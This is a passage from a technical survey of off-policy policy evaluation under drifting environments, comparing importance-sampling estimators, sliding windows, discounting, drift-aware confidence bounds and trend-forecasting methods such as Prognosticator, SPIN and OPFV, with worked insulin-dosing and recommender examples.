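Weighted importance sampling takes a weighted average of recorded returns, so its estimate can never leave their range. It is biased, but the bias shrinks as episodes accumulate. With only one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return that the behavior policy earned, so the method is no use for evaluating a new policy on a single episode. Pooling all episodes gives one average over the whole past, which forecasting was meant to avoid. Thomas and colleagues mention a version that keeps one value per episode by dividing each ordinary estimate by the average weight of all episodes. But the divisor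 is the same for every episode, so an outlier remains just as large relative to the rest.

Chandak and colleagues found a better way to combine the two ideas in Prognosticator. They fit the trend directly to the recorded returns and let the importance weights decide how much each episode counts. The trend's coefficients w are those that minimize

Σ Cᵢ(Gᵢ − φ(i)w)²

If the trend is constant, the weighted regression reduces to weighted importance sampling. Weighting helps most clearly on a day when the behavior policy took actions the candidate would almost never take. The ordinary estimate for that day is close to zero, and an unweighted regression fits it as if the candidate would have earned almost nothing. The weighted regression gives the day almost no weight, because its data contain little information about the candidate.

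The resulting forecasts are also biased. Chandak and colleagues proved that the bias disappears with enough data, but only for an environment that does not change. Weighting also cannot add information missing from the records. In the ten-step example, the average squared weight is about 141. By a common rule of thumb, 141 recorded episodes therefore provide about as much information as one episode run with the candidate policy.

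In the simulated diabetes treatment, the weighted version did best of the four methods at every speed of change. The unweighted version did about as well as a method that treats all past data equally, because doses can take any value in a range and the importance weights vary enormously. In a simpler navigation task, when the environment did not change, the weights varied little, and the weighted version had a smaller advantage and its bias hurt its performance. These comparisons use each method's best result from 2,000 combinations of settings, so a user who has to pick the settings in advance should expect worse results.

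SPIN nevertheless uses the ordinary per-decision estimates. Its theorem requires the errors to average zero and to be independent between episodes, and unbiased estimates from separate episodes can meet both conditions.

Dividing by the sum of the weights does not remove the heavy tail. *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) proves that the error margins of plain and weighted importance sampling widen much faster than necessary as the user demands more confidence. When the weights have finite variance, lowering the permitted chance of error from 5% to 0.1% widens the margin about sevenfold, whereas the best possible estimator's margin would grow by about half.

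One correction replaces each importance weight with a generalized mean of the weight and 1, which pulls extreme weights toward 1. For example, a harmonic mean that gives the number 1 a tenth of the influence turns a weight of 357 into about 9.8. The theory behind this correction covers repeated draws from an unchanging source. Drift adds a risk because the correction's bias depends on how far the behavior policy is from the candidate. If the behavior policy moves closer to the candidate over the months, the bias shrinks, and the estimates can show a trend that does not exist.

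### Adding a model of the rewards

Another way to reduce noise is to predict the rewards first and use importance sampling only for what the prediction got wrong. This is the doubly robust estimator. For a single decision with a predicted reward r̂(s, a), the estimate is

Σ π(a | s) r̂(s, a) + [π(A | S)/β(A | S)] × (R − r̂(S, A))

The sum is the reward the model predicts for the candidate policy, and the second term corrects it using the recorded action A and reward R. The estimate is unbiased if the action probabilities are right, even when the model is wrong, provided the model was not fitted to the same record. Errors in the action probabilities do not bias the estimate if the model is right.

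Even a poor model can remove most of the noise. In the insulin example, suppose a crude model predicts a return of 75 for both settings, when the true return is 90. The typical daily estimates become 75 + 1.8 × 15 = 102 and 75 + 0.2 × 15 = 78, instead of 162 and 18. Their average is still 90, but the standard error of the monthly average falls from about 13 to 3.2.

In a drifting environment, the model must come largely from old data, so its predictions go out of date. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) address this in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* with a regression-assisted estimator, an idea they took from survey sampling. They assume that rewards stay the same within an interval, such as a week, and change only at known moments between intervals. They use the old data to produce a prediction r̂, then run a regression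 on the new interval's data to find the b₁ and b₂ for which b₁ + b₂r̂ best fits the new rewards. This corrected prediction replaces r̂ in the doubly robust formula. For instance, if every reward has dropped by ten points since last week, b₁ can account for the drop.

The familiar estimators turn out to be special cases:

| Estimator | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0 | 0 |
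| Doubly robust | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted importance sampling | fitted | 0 |
| Regression-assisted | fitted | fitted |

Fitting the two numbers on the same data used for the estimate causes some bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of new records. The random error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough records the bias hardly matters and the confidence intervals become accurate.

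Liu and colleagues tested their estimator on film ratings from about 2,000 MovieLens users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days, and on a video dataset with artificial drift. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should, and were narrower than those of the other estimators that met this standard. Using data from just one earlier period greatly reduced the error. The estimator also gave the best forecasts of the next period, except on MovieLens when new records were scarce.

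Liu and colleagues also noticed that some estimators that mixed old rewards with new ones were accurate about the current interval but forecast the next one badly. They suspect that a forecasting model can cancel out the noise in nearly unbiased estimates, but not a bias. This would support SPIN's choice of estimates, though the diabetes results show that the noise can become too large for a regression to cancel out.

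The regression-assisted estimator does not fit SPIN's setting directly. The environment may change after every episode, so each interval contains one episode, and the estimator cannot fit two numbers to one data point. Liu and colleagues had ten episodes per interval when they tried the method on a ten-step decision problem, where it again generally had the lowest error. A diabetes clinic could group days into weeks if it is willing to assume nothing changes within a week. The correction term for multi-step problems also contains the product of all the ratios, so long episodes remain a problem unless the model is good.

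Shimizu and colleagues object to estimating performance period by period, because the more often the environment changes, the fewer records there are for each period. In their simulations of single decisions, with 500 to 4,000 records from one year, Prognosticator did particularly badly when data were scarce. Their own method matches past dates to the target date by features such as the season. Its estimates varied more than those of ordinary importance sampling or the doubly robust estimator, but their lower bias outweighed the extra variance. When the seasons explained little of the change in rewards, the method did no better than the others.

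They also tested it by learning a policy from one month of logs from the video app Kuaishou for use in the next month. The reward was the time a user watched divided by the length of the video. Their policy averaged 1.67 and Prognosticator's averaged 1.39. The difference could be due to chance, because each method's results had a standard deviation of about 0.6 over the ten runs.

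## Using only recent data: sliding windows and discounting

Importance sampling gives one noisy estimate of a policy's performance for each past episode, from ρ̂(π, 1) to ρ̂(π, k). The simplest way to use these estimates in a drifting environment is to average only the recent ones and expect the near future to be much the same. A sliding-window mean is the plain average of the last w estimates:

[ρ̂(π, k) + ρ̂(π, k − 1) + … + ρ̂(π, k − w + 1)] / w

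An exponentially discounted mean keeps all the estimates but shrinks the weight of each one by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for every episode that has passed since:

(1 − λ)/(1 − λᵏ) × Σ λ^(k − i) ρ̂(π, i) (summing over episodes i)

The fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1. (λ is separate from γ, which discounts rewards within an episode.)

In the invented insulin figures, the candidate policy averages 75 over six months but scores only 54 in month 7. A three-month window gives an estimate of 66, and a one-month window gives 60. The one-month estimate is still too high, but it is below the baseline policy's 62, so the baseline stays in place. An even shorter window would come closer to 54 if the estimates had no noise.

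### How long the window should be

Suppose performance changes by b per episode and each estimate has independent noise with variance σ². The estimates in the window are (w − 1)/2 episodes old on average, and the forecast is for δ episodes ahead. The window mean is therefore off by b((w − 1)/2 + δ) on average, an error known as lag. Its variance is σ²/w. The expected squared error is the square of the lag plus the variance:

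b²((w − 1)/2 + δ)² + σ²/w

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives b²((w − 1)/2 + δ) = σ²/w². If δ is small compared with w, the bracket is roughly w/2, and the best window is

w ≈ (2σ²/b²)^(1/3)

For σ = 1 and b = 0.01, this is the cube root of 20,000, or about 27 episodes. The table shows the results for other windows when δ = 1.

| Window (episodes) | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
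| Lag | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Standard error | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Noise from importance sampling makes the best window much longer. The insulin candidate loses about 0.2 points a day. If its daily returns were directly observable, with a standard deviation of 10, the best window would be about 17 days. The importance-sampled estimates from the earlier example have a standard deviation of about 73, which lengthens the best window to about 64 days. With that window, the lag is 6.5 points, more than the candidate loses in a month.

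No choice of window removes bδ, the part of the lag that comes from looking ahead. For a forecast 30 episodes ahead with b = 0.01, bδ alone is 0.30. Instead of averaging, trend regression tries to estimate b and correct for it.

Discounting involves the same trade-off. After many episodes, the discounted mean has variance σ²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), and its data have an average age of λ/(1 − λ). If λ = (w − 1)/(w + 1), both values equal those of a window of w episodes, so the two methods are equally accurate under steady drift. A window of 27 corresponds to λ = 0.929.

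They differ after a jump. Ten episodes later, 63% of the window's data still come from before the jump, compared with 48% of the weight in the discounted mean. After 27 episodes the window contains no old data, while the discounted mean still gives it 14% of the weight. (Restarting the window at the jump would be better than either, provided someone detects it.)

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

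A safety test needs a lower bound as well as an estimate. The usual 95% lower bound is the mean minus 1.645 standard errors, which allows for noise but not for lag. Suppose performance is falling by 0.01 per episode, as in the table, and the noise is normally distributed. The lower bound for the next episode is then above the true value 18% of the time with a window of 27, even though that window gives the most accurate estimate. The bound is too high 56% of the time with a window of 50, and almost always with a window of 100, because a longer window narrows the interval and moves its center further from the true value.

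If performance is rising, the lower bound is too conservative. But a test for switching policies also needs an upper bound on the baseline's performance, and that bound is too low when the baseline is improving. The test can therefore lead to an unsafe switch when the candidate is declining or the baseline is improving.

Liu and colleagues observed this failure in their recommendation experiments, where ordinary 95% intervals around sliding-window estimates contained the true value far too rarely whenever the window included earlier periods. On the MovieLens film ratings, adding even one earlier 60-day period made the intervals invalid.

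An interval that is valid for the average over the window may not be valid for the next episode. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tests whether an updated prediction model is worse than the one it replaces, using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often someone checks it. The main guarantee assumes that the data come from an unchanging source. In experiments with drift, a windowed version restored the accuracy of the intervals, but they still describe only data already collected.

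### Widening the interval to allow for drift

The interval can be repaired if performance is known to change by at most L per episode. The newest estimate in the window is then off by at most Lδ on average, the one before it by L(δ + 1), and so on. Averaging these limits over the window gives the amount to subtract from the lower bound, or add to the upper one:

L(δ + (w − 1)/2)

The noise in the estimates needs a separate margin. If the w estimates are independent and lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality their average exceeds its expected value by at most √(ln(1/α)/(2w)), with probability at least 1 − α. The inequality holds for any sample size and does not require the estimates to have the same expected value, so drift does not invalidate it.

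For example, suppose L = 0.001, w = 100, δ = 1, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the one-sided confidence level is 95%. The margin for drift is 0.001 × (1 + 49.5) ≈ 0.05, and the margin for sampling is √(ln 20/200) ≈ 0.12. If the window mean is 0.70, the lower bound is about 0.53.

This makes a safety test harder to pass. Allowing each policy a 2.5% chance of error raises the margin to about 0.19 per policy, so the candidate's average would have to exceed the baseline's by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Importance sampling also widens the margin, because its estimates can exceed 1. If the largest weight is 1.8, as in the two-dose example, the sampling margin grows from 0.12 to 0.22.

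A longer record does not help either. For L = 0.001, the best window is about 114 episodes, which still leaves a total margin of 0.17. Widening the window to 1,000 episodes lowers the sampling margin to 0.04 but raises the drift margin to 0.50.

Asymptotic bounds, which become accurate as the sample grows, are narrower. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) constructs a one-sided interval by subtracting the largest possible bias and the usual multiple of the standard error from the estimate. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.2, the sampling margin in the example is 1.645 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03 instead of 0.12.

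For two-sided intervals, they enlarge the multiple of the standard error instead, because an estimate cannot be much too high and much too low at once. In a common case of their method, the multiple rises from 1.96 to 2.18. The same calculation for a sliding window of the best length gives about 2.36.

The narrower bound can fail badly in small samples. Suppose a policy earns 1 on 99% of days and 0 on the rest, with no drift. There is a 37% chance that 100 days of records contain no bad day. In that case, the measured standard error is zero and the asymptotic lower bound is 1, above the true performance of 0.99. Hoeffding's bound is 0.88. Safety tests are meant to guard against rare disasters, so the wider bound may be the better choice in medicine, though probably not in film recommendation.

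Both kinds of bound need a value for L, which cannot be estimated from the records without further assumptions. Armstrong and Kolesár cite proofs that no method can estimate such a limit from the data and still keep its stated coverage for every function the assumptions allow, a restriction that *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) calls fundamental. Armstrong and Kolesár add that methods which appear to avoid choosing a limit choose one implicitly. A clinic would have to base L on medical knowledge about how quickly patients change. The limits on rewards and transition probabilities discussed earlier could in principle give a value for L, but it would usually be far too large to be useful.

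### A test on music and bookmark recommendations

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, used sliding windows and discounting to evaluate recommendation policies. Like the calculation above, their analysis assumes a limit on how fast a policy's value can change. If all past data count equally, the bound on the bias grows with the length of the record. With a sliding window, the bound stays at L(w − 1)/2. This is the formula above with δ = 0, because they estimate current rather than future performance.

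Their data came from the music service LastFM and the bookmarking site Delicious. For each recommendation, a policy chose among 25 items, only one of which the user had listened to or bookmarked, and received a reward of 1 for choosing that item. They divided the users into ten groups based on their social links, then created one artificial user whose tastes moved from group to group, gradually in one version of the experiment and abruptly in another. In a third version, the user's tastes did not change.

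The behavior policy chose at random 20% of the time. From its records, they estimated the performance of ten other policies, each trained on one group, and compared the estimates with the results of actually running those policies for 20,000 interactions. The mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 20 runs, were:

| | LastFM, gradual | LastFM, abrupt | LastFM, no change | Delicious, gradual | Delicious, abrupt | Delicious, no change |
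|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past data | 6.03 | 7.79 | 1.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Sliding window | 1.71 | 3.04 | 1.66 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Discounting | 1.54 | 2.98 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

When tastes changed gradually on LastFM, discounting cut the root mean squared error from about 0.078 to 0.039. Both methods also helped when tastes changed abruptly, although abrupt change violates the assumption behind the bias limits. When nothing changed, discarding old data made the estimates worse, as expected.

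The comparison favors the new methods somewhat, because Jagerman and colleagues chose the window and the discount factor by searching for the values that gave the lowest error. The best windows were 10,000 recommendations for LastFM and 50,000 for Delicious. Someone running a real service could not do this search, because they would not know the true performance of an untried policy. A clinic with one episode a day would also be unlikely to collect that many records for one patient.

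They also tried adjusting the window as the data came in. Their rule estimates the speed of change by subtracting an earlier moving average from the current one and dividing by the time between them. It then picks the window that minimizes a weighted sum of squared bias and variance. When nothing changed, this lowered the errors of both methods, for example from 1.66 to 1.41 for the sliding window on LastFM. When tastes changed, it altered the errors by less than 10% in either direction. The rule can miss a change, because the estimated speed is zero if performance rises and then falls back between the two averages.

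### Choosing the window from the data

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses a window without estimating the speed of change. Starting with r = 1, the algorithm compares the latest r observations with the latest 2r. If the two samples differ by no more than four times a margin for noise, it doubles r and compares again. Otherwise it stops and returns r.

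They proved that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the smallest error that any window could guarantee. A window's guaranteed error is its noise margin plus the largest difference between the present and any time in the window. For classification into two categories, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The method also benefits when changes cancel out. If the environment alternates between two similar conditions, a window based on the size of each change would be short, but the adaptive window can keep growing because old data remain representative.

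The constant factor matters in practice because it can be as large as 21 under the proof, and it multiplies an error bound that is already inflated. The earlier example, with σ = 1 and b = 0.01, shows the effect even when the noise margin is one standard error, which is less than the theory requires. At r = 64, drift makes the two averages differ by 0.32, but the threshold is 4/√64 = 0.5, so the window doubles to 128. If noise doesn't affect the comparisons, the algorithm stops there. The lag in estimating current performance is then 0.64, while the best window has a root mean squared error of 0.23.

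*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) selects a window by comparing each one with all the shorter ones. A window's estimated bias is the part of the difference that noise cannot explain, and the method picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise margin. If performance can change by at most L per period, the error shrinks in proportion to L^(1/3). This is the best possible rate, and the method does not need L as an input.

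Their way of comparing two models is useful for safe policy improvement. They apply the window to the difference between the models' losses, not to each model separately, so a shock that affects both equally does not shorten the window. But this does little to reduce noise from importance sampling. In the insulin example, the difference between the two policies' daily estimates has almost the same standard deviation as the candidate's estimate alone.

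Han and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real data. In one, the task was to estimate each week's share of deep learning papers among machine learning preprints. In the other, it was to predict the prices of apartments in Dubai from month to month. In both cases they used validation data from the chosen window to select one of several prediction models. The table compares the errors with those of fixed windows, measured in weeks or months:

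| | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints (error × 1,000) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Apartment prices | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window was never the best, but it avoided the large errors of the worst fixed windows. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, though nobody could have known that in advance. The experiments used a noise margin with one term left out for simplicity, so the theorem does not strictly cover the tested version.

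Later work refines these methods. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, calculates the noise margin from the data instead of assuming the worst case. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) similarly compares windows with shorter ones to find the longest window without a significant shift.

None of this provides the missing value of L. The error guarantees of Mazzetto and Upfal and of Han and colleagues depend on the true drift within the window, which the user doesn't know, so the user can't compute a numerical bound from them for a safety test. A stable-looking window shows only that any drift was too small to distinguish from noise. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues more broadly that any set of past observations is at best a substitute for the current distribution, and that users are unlikely to choose the right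 set without knowing how the data arise.

Recent data are not always the most relevant. If next month is December, a three-month window excludes data from last December, which the method of Shimizu and colleagues would use. Han and colleagues note that their windows do not exploit seasonal patterns or trends.

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets instead of an explicit window. In their simplest form, wavelets describe a series by its overall average and the differences between neighboring stretches of various lengths. The method sets small differences to zero because they are probably noise, shrinks the others, and reconstructs the latest value. The simplest wavelets achieve essentially the same error guarantee as Mazzetto and Upfal's windows. More complex wavelets can represent some trends with only a few numbers,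 where a window would have to be short to avoid lag. In numerical experiments, these wavelets gave more accurate estimates than earlier methods. The method estimates only the latest performance, so a forecast for episode k + δ also needs either a limit on drift or a trend to extend.

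## Fitting a trend and extrapolating it

When a policy's performance drifts steadily, a sliding-window or discounted mean always lags behind it. A forecast can avoid this lag by fitting a curve to the estimates ρ̂(π, 1) to ρ̂(π, k) and extrapolating it to episode k + δ, as in sales forecasting.

### Off-the-shelf forecasting on marketing data

Thomas and colleagues proposed this approach in 2017 and remarked that it was obvious in retrospect. Their procedure computes an importance sampling estimate for every past episode, then uses an existing forecasting program to predict the value for the next episode from those estimates.

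The program fits ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models. "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts from earlier values, and "moving average" means that it also uses its own recent prediction errors. "Integrated" means that it can work with the changes between neighboring values instead of the values themselves. For example, the series 1, 3, 2, 4 has changes of +2, −1 and +2. If each change undoes half of the previous one, the model predicts a fall of 1, to 3. If the series instead rises by its average change, which is 1, the model predicts 5. The program chooses among such models and sets their coefficients from the data.

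Thomas and colleagues wanted to predict how well a policy for showing promotions on a company's website would perform, treating each visitor as an episode. They counted orders rather than clicks, because a click that doesn't lead to a sale has no value in itself. In three years of data from one customer of the software company Adobe, orders per visit rose substantially, and the difference between the first 500 days and the next 500 was statistically significant (p < 0.005). On this data, they evaluated the same policy that had collected it, so every importance weight was 1 and importance sampling noise could not have caused the rise.

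They then compared ARIMA with the usual practice of averaging all past estimates, on data from three companies and on a simulation. The simulation was a version of Mountain Car in which the car accelerated a little less with every episode, as if its tires were wearing out. The policy's average return fell from about −400 to −650 over the run. These are the root mean squared errors when predicting the next value of each series:

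| | Average of all past estimates | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car with wear | 68.2 | 17.2 |
| First company (strong drift) | 0.00681 | 0.00334 |
| Second company (mild drift) | 0.00029 | 0.000248 |
| Third company (little drift) | 0.012 | 0.012 |

To judge how much each series drifted, they looked at its autocorrelation, the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by some number of periods. As the shift grows, this correlation drops to zero quickly in a stationary series and slowly in a drifting one.

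Nobody knew the true performance of the policies on the companies' websites, so Thomas and colleagues measured the forecast errors against the next estimate, which is itself noisy. Even a perfect forecast would therefore have had some error. But if that noise is independent of both forecasts, it adds the same amount to both squared errors and doesn't change their difference. For the first company the difference is 0.00681² − 0.00334² ≈ 0.000035. Averaging therefore missed the true performance by at least the square root of that, about 0.0059, and at least three quarters of its squared error came from something ARIMA avoided. This supports the paper's conclusion that drift was the main source of error, at least for that company. For the second company, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about a quarter of the squared error.

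The comparison is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks. A three-year average is easy to beat when performance drifts, and a sliding window would probably have beaten it too. The ARIMA family also includes the exponentially discounted mean as a special case. It is therefore unclear from the results how much of the gain came from anticipating a trend and how much came from giving old data less weight. The 2017 paper also has no theory of how large the forecast error may be, which a safety test needs.

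### The least-squares forecast

Prognosticator and SPIN replace ARIMA with ordinary least squares, using the episode number as the only input. Let Y be the column of k estimates, and let Φ be the matrix whose row i is φ(i), the values of the basis functions in episode i. The coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors are w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY, so the forecast is

ρ̂(π, k + δ) = φ(k + δ)w = φ(k + δ)(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY

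For a straight line, φ(i) = [i, 1]. If the estimates from four episodes are Y = [1, 3, 2, 4], the rows of Φ are [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and [4, 1]. ΦᵀΦ has the rows [30, 10] and [10, 4], and ΦᵀY is [29, 10]. Solving for w gives a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.5, so the forecast for episode 5 is 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 = 4.5.

Everything to the left of Y in the formula depends only on the episode numbers and the choice of basis. Multiplied out, it is a list of k numbers, one for each past episode, and the forecast is the sum of the estimates multiplied by these episode weights. For the straight line they are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1:

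−0.5 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 4.5

Averages have episode weights too, so the methods are easy to compare. The last column assumes that each estimate has independent noise with variance σ².

| Method | Episode weights | Forecast | Variance of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all four | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25σ² |
| Mean of the last two | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 0.5σ² |
| Straight line | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 4.5 | 1.5σ² |
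| Parabola | 0.75, −1.25, −0.75, 2.25 | 4.5 | 7.75σ² |

The fitted line gives episode 1 a negative weight, so a better result in that episode lowers the forecast. If the first estimate had been 0 instead of 1, the forecast would be 5, because lowering the left end of a line tilts its right end up. For a forecast one step ahead from k episodes, the weights rise evenly from −2/k for the oldest episode to 4/k for the newest, and roughly the first third of them are negative.

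Negative weights make it possible to prefer a policy that is improving over one that has performed better so far. A policy with estimates of 4, 4, 4, 4 did at least as well in every episode as the one with 1, 3, 2, 4, yet its forecast of 4 is lower. A method whose weights are all zero or more, such as any window average or discounted mean, could never rank the second policy higher, because the weighted sum of its estimates can't exceed that of a policy that did at least as well in every episode.

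If the environment does not change, the negative weights do not bias the forecast. Chandak and colleagues prove that the weights always add up to 1 if the basis includes a constant, so when every estimate has the same expected value, the forecast has that expected value too. With bounded basis functions, the forecast also converges to the true performance as the record grows. The proof applies only to a policy fixed in advance. If a search picks the policy with the highest forecast out of many, that forecast will usually be too high, for the same reason that SPIN needs held-out data.

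### Prognosticator

Prognosticator searches for the policy with the best forecast, whereas Thomas and colleagues evaluated policies they were given. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as those that set CF and CR in the insulin formula. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the current policy for δ episodes. Store the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability with which the policy chose each action.
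2. Use per-decision importance sampling to estimate what the policy with parameters θ would have earned in each past episode.
3. Fit the trend, forecast each of the next δ episodes, and average those forecasts.
4. Change θ slightly in the direction that raises this average plus the entropy bonus. Go back to step 2, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. Put the new policy to use and return to step 1.

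The method averages over δ episodes because the new policy will stay in use that long. In the experiments, δ was 1, 3 or 5, with 10 to 30 rounds of adjustment for each episode in the batch.

Step 4 is a policy gradient method: it uses the derivative of the forecast with respect to θ. By the chain rule, this derivative is the sum over past episodes of the episode weight times the derivative of that episode's estimate. For a single episode, the latter is

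Σ [d log π(Aᵗ | Sᵗ)/dθ] × (γᵗCᵗRᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹Cᵗ⁺¹Rᵗ⁺¹ + …) (summing over steps t)

The term in round brackets is the sum of the importance-weighted rewards from step t onward. An ordinary policy gradient makes a recorded action more likely if high rewards followed it. In an episode with a negative weight, high rewards make the action less likely. With the four-episode weights above, the search moves toward actions that were followed by high rewards in episode 4 and, half as strongly, away from actions that were followed by high rewards in episode 1. An action followed by equally high rewards in all four episodes still becomes more likely, since the weights add up to 1.

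Chandak and colleagues explain this as moving toward policies whose performance is rising, which makes sense if the early estimates show what the environment was like at the time, but they may reflect luck instead. The ten-step example of importance sampling produced weights in the hundreds, so suppose that one estimate out of 100 is 300 points too high. This error raises the next forecast by 12 points if it falls on the last day, but lowers it by 6 if it falls on the first, even though the actions the candidate policy tends to take went well that day. The search can then raise the forecast by moving away from those actions.

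Prognosticator has some protection against this. The experiments capped the importance ratios at 5, 10 or 15, which introduced some bias, and the weighted regression described earlier is less sensitive to extreme weights. In simulations, Prognosticator generally performed better under fast change than two methods that don't forecast. But it has no safety test, so it adopts the policy with the best forecast, however uncertain that forecast is.

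### What extrapolation costs

The supplement to the SPIN paper by Chandak and colleagues gives the variance of the forecast for any basis:

φ(k + δ)(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΩΦ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(k + δ)ᵀ

Ω is a diagonal matrix that holds the noise variance of each episode's estimate. The expression is the sum of each episode's squared weight times its noise variance. For a straight-line fit, the newest episodes have the largest weights, so the forecast is noisiest when the latest data come from a behavior policy unlike the candidate.

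If all episodes are equally noisy, a straight line that looks one step ahead has a variance of

(4k + 2)σ² / (k(k − 1))

The mean of the same k estimates has a variance of σ²/k. For long records, the line's forecast for the next episode therefore has about four times the variance of the mean and about twice the standard error. The variance ratio is higher for short records (six in the four-episode table) and grows as the forecast reaches further ahead. With 100 recorded episodes, it is 4.1 for the next episode, 8.6 for the thirtieth episode ahead, and almost 28 for the hundredth.

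More flexible curves give forecasts with higher variance. For long records, the one-step-ahead forecast from a polynomial with d coefficients has about d² times the variance of a mean, which is 9 times for a parabola (d = 3) and 49 times for d = 7. Chandak and colleagues let d be 3, 5 or 7.

Whether a fitted line predicts better than a sliding window depends on how much data there is. Under steady drift, the best window of w episodes has an expected squared error of about 1.5σ²/w for the next episode. A line fitted to all k episodes has no lag, and its error is about 4σ²/k. The line is therefore more accurate when the full record is more than about 2.7 times as long as the best window.

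The insulin candidate is close to this limit. With importance sampling noise of 73 points a day and a decline of 0.2 points a day, the best window was 64 days, and its root mean squared error for the next day is about 11.2. A line through all 180 days gives 10.9. Six months of daily records are therefore barely enough for the line to do better than the window, even though the decline in this invented example is perfectly straight. The line's standard error for the average of month 7 is about 12 points, which is larger than the 8 points by which the candidate will trail the baseline policy.

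More data would help only if the line continued to fit. A patient's performance is much less likely to follow a straight line over two years than over six months, so by the time there is enough data to estimate the slope precisely, a single line may no longer fit.

### Waves that return to their starting point

Chandak and colleagues mostly used a Fourier basis because trends are rarely linear. In their simulated recommender system, where users' interests went through seasonal cycles, Fourier and polynomial bases both did well, and a straight line did poorly.

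Because waves repeat, a natural way to rescale the episode number can cause a problem. Prognosticator's appendix divides it by the largest number that will occur, K + δ, where K is the current episode and δ is how many episodes ahead the furthest forecast reaches. The rescaled number x then runs from 0 to 1, with the furthest forecast at x = 1. Every wave has the same value at x = 1 as at x = 0, so the forecast for the end of the period is the fitted value at its beginning.

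The invented insulin candidate, which falls steadily from 90 in month 1 to 54 in month 7, shows the damage. With x = i/7, these are the forecasts for month 7:

| Basis, in addition to a constant | Forecast for month 7 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 54 |
| One sine and one cosine, period 7 months | 75 |
| Two cosines, periods 7 and 3.5 months | 75 |
| Two cosines, periods 14 and 7 months | 59 |

A wave that falls over the six recorded months must rise again before its period ends, and in month 7 it is halfway back up. Its forecast for that month is therefore 75, the same as the six-month average that forecasting was meant to improve on.

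The appendix also drops the sines, which halves the number of coefficients. The stated reason is that sines are only needed to represent odd functions, those with f(−x) = −f(x), and this property doesn't matter when time is never negative. That reasoning is sound for cos(πnx), where the longest wave has a period of twice the range, but not for the cos(2πnx) printed in the paper. A sum of those cosines is symmetric around x = ½, so it can't represent a steady rise or fall, and its fit to the candidate's six months is a flat line at 75. Anyone who reuses the released code should check which of the two frequencies it contains. The basis in SPIN's supplement has both sines and cosines, so its fit doesn't have to be symmetric, but it still returns to its starting value after a full period.

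Halving the frequency, as in the last row of the table, solves most of the problem. The forecast of 59 is below the baseline's 62, so the doctor's settings would stay in place. The forecast is still five points too high because all these cosines are flat at x = 1, so the fitted curve levels off where the forecast is made. But the leveling off also reduces noise. For long records and short forecasts, fitting d such functions (counting the constant) gives a forecast with about 2d − 1 times the variance of a mean. For d = 3 that is 5 times, compared with 9 for a parabola.

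Dividing by K + δ also stretches the waves as the record grows. After one year the basis contains a yearly wave, but after a year and a half its waves have periods of eighteen months, nine months, six months and so on, none of which is a year. If the user knows that the pattern is yearly, it is better to fix x = i/365. The record should then cover more than one year, since part of a cycle gives little information about the rest.

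### Borrowing from the same season or weekday

Someone who knows that Saturdays resemble Saturdays can use this without fitting a curve. The method of Shimizu and colleagues for single decisions, OPFV (Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value), does so with a time feature, a rule that sorts dates into groups, for example by weekday. For a target date t′, OPFV averages the following quantity over all n records:

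Σ π(a | sᵢ) r̂(sᵢ, a, t′) + (mᵢ/p) × [π(aᵢ | sᵢ)/β(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × (Rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ, tᵢ))

The sum runs over the possible actions a, and the model r̂ predicts the reward from the state, the action and the date. The marker mᵢ is 1 if record i's date is in the same group as the target date and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of dates in that group. Without the factor mᵢ/p, the formula would be much like the doubly robust estimator.

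If a policy earns 10 on Saturdays and 4 on other days, its average over the whole week is about 4.9. To estimate its reward for next Saturday, OPFV without its reward model multiplies Saturday rewards by 7 and all others by 0, which gives an average of 10. But only a seventh of the records contribute, so the standard error is at least 2.6 times what it would be if all of them did.

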